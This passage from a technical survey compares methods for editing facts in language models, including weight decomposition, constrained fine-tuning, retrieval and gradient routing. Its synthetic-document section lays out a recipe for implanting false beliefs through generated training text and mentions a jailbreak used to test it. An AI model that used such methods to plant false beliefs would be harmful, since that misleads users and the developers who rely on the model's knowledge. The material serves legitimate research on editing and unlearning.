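So even this simple association involves many parts, most of which also serve a closely related association. An editor might not need to change them all, since removing a single subcomponent from the full model was enough to make "his" the top prediction for the princess. But at least one subcomponent in the gender pathway responded both to words about women and to apparently unrelated scientific text, so changing it could have side effects unrelated to its main function.

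### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. After the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, the model should always predict "o". A colon has many other uses, so the edit has to depend on context, not just the token.

They found six subcomponents in the output matrix of one MLP layer that responded to the first characters of emoticons and very little to anything else. They chose one of them, kept its read direction $v_c$ and replaced its write direction. If $\hat e$ is the direction that the unembedding matrix uses for "o", scaled to length 1, the edit is

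$$W' = W - (u_c + \alpha\,\hat e)\,v_c^\top$$

This replaces the write vector $u_c$ with $-\alpha\,\hat e$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because $v_c \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent, so the two negatives cancel and "o" becomes more likely.

They measured the side effects with two KL divergences between the original and edited models:

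- $D_{\text{KL, surrounding}}$ covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each token where the subcomponent is important.
- $D_{\text{KL, global}}$ covers tokens from the whole dataset where the subcomponent is not important.

For comparison, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train a small addition to the same matrix. The training rewarded the model for predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised KL divergence on the surrounding tokens. They varied the weight of this penalty and $\alpha$ in the manual edit, then plotted the probability of "o" against each kind of side effect.

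| LoRA training examples | Better tradeoff on surrounding text | Better tradeoff globally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

With only ten examples, LoRA protected the kind of text it had seen but did more damage elsewhere. With 947, it beat the manual edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues call the task "cherry picked" because they chose one for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also say they tried the first interpretable edit they thought of. A write direction that interfered less with the layer between the edited matrix and the output might have worked better.

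The comparison also favours the manual edit because the researchers used the chosen subcomponent to select LoRA's training examples and measured success only on tokens where that subcomponent was active. If the subcomponent missed some emoticons, the edit would miss them too, but the test would not include them.

Rewriting a subcomponent is riskier than removing it, because the ablations in VPD's training don't guarantee that the edit will be narrow. They establish that weakening or removing a subcomponent is harmless where its importance is 0, but they don't require $v_c \cdot x$ to be zero there. For example, one attention subcomponent responds strongly to most verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". After other words, the old write direction may have no effect, but a new one could.

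### Training a single number

A later, exploratory experiment with the same model and decomposition gave a more favourable result. A member of the VPD team tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. He used gradient descent to adjust only the factors that multiply existing subcomponents, instead of choosing a new write direction by hand.

He started with 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. The edit worked but also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. An automatic labelling system had described most of the 16 as responding to foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone. Training that subcomponent's factor, a single number, on about four German tokens reduced German to random guessing. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do this with similarly little damage to English.

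The training had penalised only changes to English, yet the single-number edit left French and Spanish almost untouched, while LoRA damaged both. LoRA still damaged them when it was restricted to the matrix that contained the subcomponent, so the particular direction within that matrix seems to have mattered. The single-number edit did damage Italian, which suggests that the subcomponent's label was slightly wrong.

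The small amount of data is less impressive than it sounds, because VPD had already used plenty of German text to find the subcomponent. Nobody has compared this edit with one based on a sparse autoencoder. The edit also suppresses a broad skill, which is easier than replacing one answer with another.

### Decomposing only what an edit needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and most of its subcomponents are irrelevant to any particular edit. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) propose decomposing only the parts that process a chosen set of inputs. They tested this on two lines of Python code. Programmers usually abbreviate the software libraries numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd", so a model that has read enough code completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd".

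The obvious approach is to run the decomposition on these two prompts alone. This fails because the prompts use only a few of the directions that a matrix can read, and nothing determines how the subcomponents treat the rest. Suppose the only training input for the two-dimensional matrix is the tower's key, $(1, 0)$. Then the split

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

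looks perfect. The subcomponent gives the right output for the tower by itself, and the remainder contributes nothing. But removing the subcomponent to erase the tower's location changes the Colosseum's output from $(0, 1)$ to $(-5, 1)$. The 5 could have been any number, since no training input depended on it.

Targeted decomposition avoids this by training on general text as well:

- On the target prompts, it adversarially ablates the remainder, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions without relying on it.
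- On general text, the remainder stays fully in place and does most of the work. The minimality loss still applies, so the subcomponents should be removable wherever the text doesn't need them.

In the example, the Colosseum would now appear in the general text. Removing the subcomponent would have to leave its output unchanged, so the 5 must become 0.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to a 12-block transformer with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. They found 248 subcomponents, some important only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. Some of the shared ones were also often active on other text, for example at the start of every line.

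Removing the subcomponents specific to one library erased that library's completion and kept the other library's. On general text, the KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01, which is about the effect of shifting an even choice between two words to 57:43. Decomposing the same model using only the two promptsrather produced subcomponents that caused heavy side effects when any of them was removed.

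They then tried to make the model import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". For this they chose two pairs of subcomponents in the tenth block, one pair in the attention value matrix and one in the MLP output matrix, and swapped the write directions within each pair. Let $a_{\text{np}}$ and $a_{\text{pd}}$ be the values of $v \cdot x$ for the numpy and pandas subcomponents on their own prompts. To reproduce the pandas output on the numpy prompt, the numpy subcomponent needs the write vector

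$$u_{\text{np}}' = \frac{a_{\text{pd}}}{a_{\text{np}}}\,u_{\text{pd}}$$

and the pandas subcomponent needs the reverse. The read directions stay the same.

The swap worked on both prompts and when the lines appeared in ordinary code. KL divergence stayed below 0.1 on most tokens of general text, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons. This limit is looser than the one for the erasure, and a divergence of 0.1 corresponds to shifting an even choice to about 71:29. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that they tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they didn't select a success from many attempts.

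This is better evidence for precise editing than the emoticon experiment. The edit resembles a change to two fact triples, (numpy, is imported as, np) and (pandas, is imported as, pd), and the decomposition's training did not include any swaps. But they compared the results only with the naive decomposition, not with ROME or LoRA. They also acknowledge that a short, fixed string such as "import numpy as" is an easy target. The model doesn't have to recognise the library under another name or use the abbreviation to answer a question.

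A broader target was harder to isolate. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for everything that processes CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Their search took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. With only these subcomponents, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on English and other programming languages.

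Removing all 1,638 subcomponents would have affected more than CSS, because many of them also process other text. The researchers picked out subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone could remove the model's whole CSS ability without side effects.

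### Linking weight components to activation features

VPD judges its subcomponents by their effect on the model's final predictions. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that this signal becomes too indirect in larger models. Their method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together. Each autoencoder feature switches one rank-one weight component on or off, and the active components have to reproduce the output of the matrix itself:

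$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Here $g_c$ is 1 when the corresponding feature is active and 0 otherwise.

They tested edits on one matrix in each of three models. For each edit, they chose a feature from a separately trained autoencoder, found the weight components that affected it most and removed them from the matrix. They then divided the change in the chosen feature by the change in all the others. The table compares this score with the score for removing the same number of random components, so a value of 1 means the chosen components did no better than random ones. PD Transcoder is a simpler version of their method in which one direction both detects the feature and reads the input.

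| Edit | Model | ASPD | PD Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| One feature | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| One feature | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Several features | GPT-2 small | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Several features | Gemma-2-2B | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Several features | Qwen-3-8B | 11.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

VPD never did better than random removal. On the two larger models, its components were also close to uninterpretable. A language model asked to pick out the one text in five that came from a different component was right 20% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

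These are bad results for VPD, but they don't settle whether it can support edits. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD baseline themselves and applied it to one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. The test used by Cao and colleagues also measures changes in autoencoder features, which may favour a method whose components are trained alongside such features. Still, model size can't fully explain the poor results, since VPD did no better than random on GPT-2 small, which is less than twice as large as the model Bushnaq and colleagues used.

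ASPD has its own weaknesses as a basis for editing. Its components don't have to add up to the original matrix, because Cao and colleagues left out that requirement after it gave mixed or worse results. The absolute scores were also low for every method, with the chosen features changing at most about 5% as much as the others. The test only removed components and measured features, so it doesn't show that ASPD could give a fact a new object.

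### A component computed from examples

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, skip the search for parts altogether. They start with examples of the knowledge they want to isolate and calculate a matching component of each weight matrix:

$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger$$

The matrix $\Sigma^+$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the inputs that the target examples produce, and $\Sigma^-$ is the same sum for examples that the edit should leave alone. The symbol $\dagger$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which equals the inverse when one exists. To erase the knowledge, they subtract a multiple of $W^+$ from $W$.

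Suppose the target is the Eiffel Tower, with key $(1, 0)$, and the edit should protect the Pantheon, with key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives

$$W^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting this from the identity matrix erases the tower's value and leaves the Pantheon's unchanged, but it moves the Colosseum's from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.75, 1)$. AlphaEdit's projection produced the same read direction, $(1, -0.75)$, in the same situation, with the same kind of side effect on the Colosseum. So although Kwon and colleagues describe their components as memory traces, their method has more in common with AlphaEdit than with VPD. The user decides what the component should contain by choosing the examples.

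They tested it on image classifiers, where it removed single classes with little effect on the others, and on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning. After the edit, the model's score for exact memorisation was 0.028, compared with about 0.095 for the best methods that use repeated training. Those methods needed roughly 30 times as much computation. But the edit scored 0.645 for privacy, while the best of them reached 0.955, and several of them preserved the model's general usefulness better.

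The largest components, relative to the original weights, were in the attention query and key matrices and in the extra input matrix that newer MLP layers have. Editing only these matrices worked about as well as editing all the matrices. ROME and MEMIT change the MLP output matrix instead. Kwon and colleagues erased knowledge in these tests but didn't insert new answers.

### Limits of the evidence

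**Robustness.** If VPD has labelled its subcomponents correctly, no combination of unimportant ones should matter much. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the adversary more steps to find harmful masks:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents nearly destroys the model's predictions.

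Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a goal. A determined adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from thousands of inactive subcomponents, but an editor would be very unlikely to find the same combination by chance. This argument is reasonable for a single edit but less reassuring for a long sequence of edits, where small disturbances can accumulate without anyone searching for them. None of these experiments applied hundreds of edits to the same model.

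**Redundancy.** Minimality may cause a decomposition to miss backup copies of a fact. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, the loss is lower when only one counts as important. Adversarial ablation doesn't correct this, because removing the backup has no effect while the other mechanism is in place. In targeted decomposition, the backup then ends up in the remainder. If an editor removed only the mechanism that was found, the model would still give the old answer.

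Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such cases by removing subcomponents both from the full model and from a version without the remainder. If this does much more damage in the reduced version, the remainder probably contains a backup. In a toy model deliberately trained to learn the same task twice, the decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They found some signs of this problem for CSS, but none for the import statements. The successful erasure of "np" and "pd" from the full model also suggests that those completions had no strong backup. However, the test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so they consider the question open.

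The largest model in which researchers in these studies rewrote a completion by changing subcomponents has 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. GPT-J, which researchers edited with ROME in 2022, is about 70 times larger. Cao and colleagues worked with an eight-billion-parameter model, but they used a different kind of decomposition on a single matrix and edited no facts. Targeted decomposition reduces the computation needed but still requires a training run for each set of targets, while a ROME edit takes seconds once the statistics for ordinary keys are available.

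**Several facts about one subject.** Even a much larger decomposition might not separate the facts that editors most need to separate. In GPT-style models, the Eiffel Tower's location and height share a key. Suppose one subcomponent reads this key along $v$ and writes the location $u_1$, and another reads it along the same $v$ and writes the height $u_2$. Their sum is

$$u_1 v^\top + u_2 v^\top = (u_1 + u_2)\,v^\top$$

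which is itself a single rank-one matrix. Both would be important on the same tokens, so the minimality and frequency losses would favour merging them. The editor would then have to work out which part of the combined write vector concerns the location, and this is the problem that existing editing methods already struggle with.

Vigouroux and Sharkey observed similar merging. In the four-layer model, their targeted decomposition described the two import statements with 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition used 1,708 for the same inputs. They explain that subcomponents can merge when they are always active together in the target data, and recommend choosing data that separates the functions of interest. For the tower, this might mean adding other buildings in Paris and other structures of the same height. The decomposition could then find one subcomponent for being in Paris and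 another for being 330 metres tall, but editing the first would change the model's location for every building in Paris, including the tower.

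## Editing without decomposing the network

Several methods that don't decompose the network now insert facts more reliably than ROME or AlphaEdit, and some leave the original weights unchanged. If precise editing required decomposition, these methods should either fail to insert the fact or damage something else. How strongly their success counts against that requirement depends on each method's trade-offs.

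### Fine-tuning on all the edits together

Fine-tuning performed very poorly in most earlier comparisons, but some researchers suspected that those comparisons had set it up badly. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that ordinary fine-tuning could match or beat specialised editors on large batches of edits after two small changes, including training only on the tokens of the new answer.

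Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame the order of training for fine-tuning's poor results in editing. They call the usual order in editing studies depth-first, because the model trains on one fact until it has memorised it, then moves to the next and never returns. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first and goes through the whole set of facts several times in small batches.

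In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received 1,000 zsRE edits in five groups of 200. With depth-first training, success on the first group had fallen to 51% by the end, compared with 96% on the last group. With breadth-first training, every group ended between 97% and 99%, and generality rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. The average score on general tasks was still only 39.3%, compared with 57.3% for the unedited model, but training on several facts per step recovered much of that loss.

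They then tried 160 places to train in the same model, five in each of its 32 layers. Almost all gave near-perfect reliability, consistent with what Hase and colleagues found for ROME. Training preserved general abilities best when it changed only the input or output matrix of an MLP layer, usually a late one. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains a small part of the model, a single MLP output matrix in both Llama and Qwen. The table compares it with AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits, using freely generated answers. All figures are percentages. The unedited models scored 57.3 (Llama) and 58.5 (Qwen) on the general tasks.

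| Model | Dataset | Method | Reliability | Generality | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zsRE | AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | zsRE | AlphaEdit | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
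| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | zsRE | LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 32.2 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.7 | 11.8 | 58.5 |

LocFT-BF also handled 100,000 zsRE edits to a model with 72 billion parameters. Reliability was 99.8% and generality was 57.6%, while the score on general tasks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

The comparison somewhat favours LocFT-BF, because breadth-first training can return to every fact, while a sequential editor can't revisit earlier ones. But when a new fact arrives, LocFT-BF has to train again on the accumulated list. At the 0.27 seconds per edit measured on Llama, retraining on 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours, which would be fine for a monthly update but too slow after every new fact.

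The bigger problem is that Yang, Tang and colleagues measured reliability, generality, general abilities and speed, but not locality. *KLOD* reports locality for the same number of edits to the same Llama model. LocFT-BF preserved 51.2% of unrelated answers on zsRE and only 1.9% on CounterFact. The CounterFact edits also lowered the average on five general benchmarks from 62.1% to 41.9%, although Yang, Tang and colleagues found almost no loss on the same benchmarks. Different settings may explain the disagreement. Either way, this kind of fine-tuning is reliable at a scale where most editors fail, but it also changes many unrelated answers.

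### Limiting what training may change

*KLOD* attributes the low locality to the fine-tuning loss. Ordinary training can make "Rome" more probable by raising its score or by lowering the scores of all the other tokens, and the loss does not penalise changes in the other tokens' probabilities relative to one another. Training also keeps increasing the probability of "Rome" after it is already very high.

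The method stops pushing a token once its probability reaches a threshold, set to 0.85 in the main tests. It also penalises changes to the relative probabilities of all the other tokens:

$$q(v) = \frac{P(v)}{1 - P(o^*)}, \qquad v \neq o^*$$

The penalty is the KL divergence between $q$ before and after the edit. A further KL penalty covers the tokens before the answer.

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "London" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.1, so "Paris" is twice as likely as "London". An ideal edit that raises "Rome" to 0.85 would keep that ratio, leaving "Paris" with 0.10 and "London" with 0.05. Keeping the ratio protects the rest of the distribution, but it also leaves the old answer in second place.

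After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama, the average KL divergence at the answers to unrelated prompts was 1.1, compared with 10.1 for LocFT-BF, but generality fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. On Qwen, generality rose from 55.2% to 68.1% and locality from 8.1% to 29.5%. Even so, more than half of the unrelated answers changed in each model.

EtCon, the method of Li and colleagues, limits the size of each training step instead. It trains selected MLP layers to raise the ratio

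$$r_t = \frac{P_\theta(y_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

where $y_t$ is a token of the training answer and $P_{\text{old}}$ comes from the model just before the current edit. Once the ratio exceeds $1 + \epsilon$, the token no longer affects training. With their setting of $\epsilon = 0.6$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.10 stops receiving support at 0.16. The training text also includes reasoning written by the unedited model, with the new answer put in place of the old one, so that the model doesn't learn only an isolated answer.

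Such a cautious edit is too weak by itself. On CounterFact, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a reliability of 3.3%. A second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several complete answers to each question, a set of rules scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Reliability then rose to 67.1%.

On zsRE, EtCon reached 73.5% reliability and 63.1% generality after 1,000 sequential edits, compared with 18.7% and 14.0% for AlphaEdit. The edited model answered 30.2% of unrelated questions correctly, down from 38.6% before editing. The second stage, reinforcement learning, seems to matter more than the form of the first. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning raised reliability on zsRE from 16.6% to 62.9%, though it did little for a model with no edits. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes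 produces, so the first stage may mainly need to get the model to produce the new answer occasionally.

The model could still produce the old answers after these edits. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for concise answers, the model sometimes gave both the old fact and the new one. Without the reward for consistency, it often stated the new fact and then immediately retracted it.

Constrained fine-tuning therefore meets the reliability requirement and mostly preserves general abilities, but it still loses a good deal of locality. Its results suggest that inserting thousands of facts without collapse doesn't require understanding the network's parts. They don't show that precise editing is possible without decomposition, though no edit based on decomposition has faced a comparable test either.

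### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives the model much more evidence for a new fact. Slocum and colleagues found that it produced deeper changes than prompting or AlphaEdit did. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe how it works. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, the steps would be:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the tower stands in Rome, including how it came to be there, and extract a list of key facts from it.
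2. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as guidebooks or engineering reports, and then ideas for individual documents.
3. Have the model write several documents for each idea. It should see the full description each time, so that the documents don't contradict one another.
4. Have it revise each document, removing placeholders and any sentence that gives the true location.
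5. Train the target model to predict this text, as if it were more of the text from its original training.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues used 10,000 to 80,000 documents per fact, usually 40,000, and trained on each document once. For the open models, they mostly trained LoRA adapters. Training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B worked better for highly implausible facts. More documents and more passes through them also strengthened the effect.

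The documents may not need to be very varied. On the strictest test, where a model sees the true and false versions side by side and picks the more likely one, a million tokens of rewordings of the original description worked about as well as a million tokens of documents. The revision step helped only modestly once the researchers fixed a bug that had hidden the description from the model writing the first drafts. Before they found the bug, revision had seemed essential.

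Training had little effect on the general abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini's abilities declined much more, probably because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required every document to be formatted as a chat reply.

For plausible facts, putting the description in the system prompt worked at least as well as training. The case for training is stronger when the model has to resist pressure to return to the old fact. In one experiment, Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained Haiku on false instructions for dangerous tasks, such as making methamphetamine. When they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, Haiku almost always gave the false instructions. They didn't test whether further training could bring back the true ones, and they note that many unlearning methods fail such a test.

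#### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

A small probing study looked at what else changes, using Llama-3 models with three and eight billion parameters. It trained them on documents about three false claims: wrong advice for baking cakes, a new dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and mathematical results that depend on where one is. The probe used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements:

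$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(w \cdot a)$$

Here $a$ is the activation for a new statement, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the probe classifies the statement as true. The table gives the average of this number in the larger model over 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China".

| Training text | True statements | False statements | Gap |
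|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False cake advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False claim about mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Airline booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Genuine mathematical reasoning | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The study concluded that training on false facts makes truth harder to read from a model's activations. That conclusion seems too specific, since training on genuine mathematical reasoning narrowed the gap more than training on the cake documents did. A change in the kind of text may explain part of the effect.

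Raising the score of a false claim did not always raise the scores of claims that follow from it. In the larger model, the claim about mathematics raised the scores of related statements by an average of 0.16. The cake documents raised the score of the false claim by 0.38 but left the scores of related statements almost unchanged. In the smaller model, the scores of related statements rose in all three cases, but those of some unrelated statements also changed. With only 20 statements in each group, these results are suggestive at best. They fit a familiar tradeoff in which keeping a change narrow may also prevent it from reaching the claims it implies.

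Training on synthetic documents does best on generality, but it changes much more than a single fact. To teach a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, someone has to decide how the tower got there and what now stands in its place in Paris, and the documents teach these details too. The method's success is therefore evidence that a model can learn to reason with and act on a new claim without decomposition, but it is little evidence about whether decomposition is needed to change one fact and nothing else.

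### Storing the change outside the original weights

A system can also leave the original weights alone and intervene only when a question concerns an edited fact. GRACE does this with a codebook attached to one layer. Each entry has a stored activation $k_i$, a replacement output $v_i$ found by gradient descent, and a radius $\epsilon_i$. If $h$ is the incoming activation, $k_i$ is the nearest stored one and $f$ is the original layer, the output is

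$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| \le \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the edit prompt about the tower gives the activation $(1, 0)$ and its codebook entry has a radius of 0.1. If a rewording gives $(0.8, 0.3)$, the distance is 0.36, so the codebook does nothing and the model answers "Paris". A larger radius would cover the rewording but might also cover questions about the Louvre.

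WISE copies an MLP output matrix and trains the edits into the copy, called a side memory. For each question, it measures how much the outputs of the two matrices differ, and uses the copy if the difference is large enough. The edits don't affect questions sent to the original matrix, but they share weights in the copy and can interfere with one another.

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues build the prompt from three kinds of example. For the Eiffel Tower, one kind would state that it is in Rome, another would reword that statement, and a third would state that the Louvre is in Paris. A search collects candidates, then a small trained network selects them one at a time and determines when to stop. An earlier system was trained only on whether the edit succeeded, so it dropped the examples that protect neighbouring facts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues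 therefore penalise the network during training when the language model fails on a rewording or a neighbouring fact.

He and colleagues tested a simpler system, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). It stores every new fact as text, searches the stored facts when it receives a question, and adds a fact to the prompt only if it finds a relevant one. The table gives results, in per cent, for zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Consequences" covers other names for the subject, reversed relations and questions that require further reasoning.

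| Method | Reliability | Generality | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

As the example suggests, GRACE worked for many of the original questions and almost none of the rewordings. But its reliability varies greatly between tests. Li and colleagues measured it at only 5.5% on zsRE with a similar Llama model.

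SCR was much better at using the new facts, presumably because the model could read them like any other text. But on another dataset, it reduced the share of unrelated questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered correctly from 29.7% to 11.6%.

All these systems leave the old fact in the network. If someone deletes the codebook, the side memory or the stored text, the model again places the tower in Paris. Mistaken edits are therefore easy to undo, but these systems are unsuitable for removing private data.

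### Half a million real updates

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared these approaches at a scale closer to real use. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 question-answer pairs drawn from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. Many of the changes added a fact instead of replacing one, so the benchmark tests learning new facts as much as overwriting old ones. The researchers applied the updates in eight rounds to five models with seven or eight billion parameters.

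ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse, but within 10,000 updates it was no better than the unedited model. Fine-tuning with small LoRA additions did well for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting point. Blending the old and new LoRA weights after each round, with a blending weight of 0.25, made fine-tuning much more stable, and over the full sequence this version beat all the specialised editors in the comparison.

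Retrieval did best by a wide margin. The system stored the questions with their answers and added the two closest matches to each prompt. It was almost perfect on the original questions, which it only had to look up. It also answered 78.6% of reworded questions correctly, and 66.2% of questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. The model took at most twice as long to answer.

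Accuracy on reworded questions from earlier rounds fell as the store filled up, because the search returned more irrelevant entries. So a system can fail to apply some old edits even when it stores all of them intact.

Retrieval barely helped with questions that combine two updates. For example, one update could be that the podcast is named after the iPod, and the other that Apple makes the iPod. A question about which company makes the product the podcast is named after doesn't mention the iPod, so the search is unlikely to find the second fact. The search found both facts in only about 10% of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them. The system searched only once, and searching again after the model has worked out the first step might help.

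The comparison didn't include AlphaEdit, EtCon or LocFT-BF. When Yang, Tang and colleagues tested LocFT-BF on 3,000 questions from the benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.9% reliability and 73.8% generality. The gap between retrieval and the best fine-tuning may therefore be smaller than it appears in the comparison, at least for a few thousand facts.

Retrieval makes decomposing the network largely unnecessary for keeping a model's answers up to date. But retrieval doesn't edit the weights, so we can't infer from it whether precise weight edits require decomposition.

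### Training a network so that knowledge is separable

A developer who still controls the training can try to put certain knowledge in its own part of the network from the start. This is the idea behind gradient routing, which sends the learning signal from chosen texts to chosen parts of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Suppose a developer may later want to remove biology:

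1. Before training, the developer labels texts about biology and reserves some of the weights for them. Call the reserved weights $\theta_F$ and the rest $\theta_R$.
2. When the model trains on a labelled text, it makes its predictions and computes gradients as usual. The method then sets the gradients for $\theta_R$ to zero, so only the reserved weights change:

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_F} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R$$

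3. Other text trains the rest of the network, which has to learn to work without the reserved weights.
4. After training, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero.

$\eta$ is the size of the training step. The earlier version of gradient routing masks the gradients of activations in some layers, which also cuts off the signal that passes through those activations to earlier layers. Masking the gradients of weights blocks only the updates to those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that masking weight gradients does less harm to the knowledge that should stay. When applied to every layer, this method also keeps more of the unwanted knowledge out of the other weights.

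The main alternative to SGTM is to filter the training data. The study compared SGTM with two filters, using models trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For the same loss of other knowledge, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

SGTM's advantage over filtering comes partly from how it handles labelling errors. If a filter misses a biology article, that article trains the whole model. With SGTM, unlabelled biology texts still mostly changed the reserved weights, probably because those weights already contributed most to predicting biology and so received most of the correction.

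Unlike the other methods here, SGTM meets the requirement of actually removing knowledge, and it does so with limited loss of other abilities. But developers must choose the target before training, and they can't apply SGTM to a model that is already trained.

This success is evidence that developers don't need to find the parts of a finished network, but only for broad topics chosen in advance. It arguably supports the reasoning behind decomposition, because removal works better when knowledge has its own weights. The method would be poorly suited to changing a single fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. The developer would have to reserve weights for that fact before training, label every text that mentions it, and still use another method to make the model answer "Rome".
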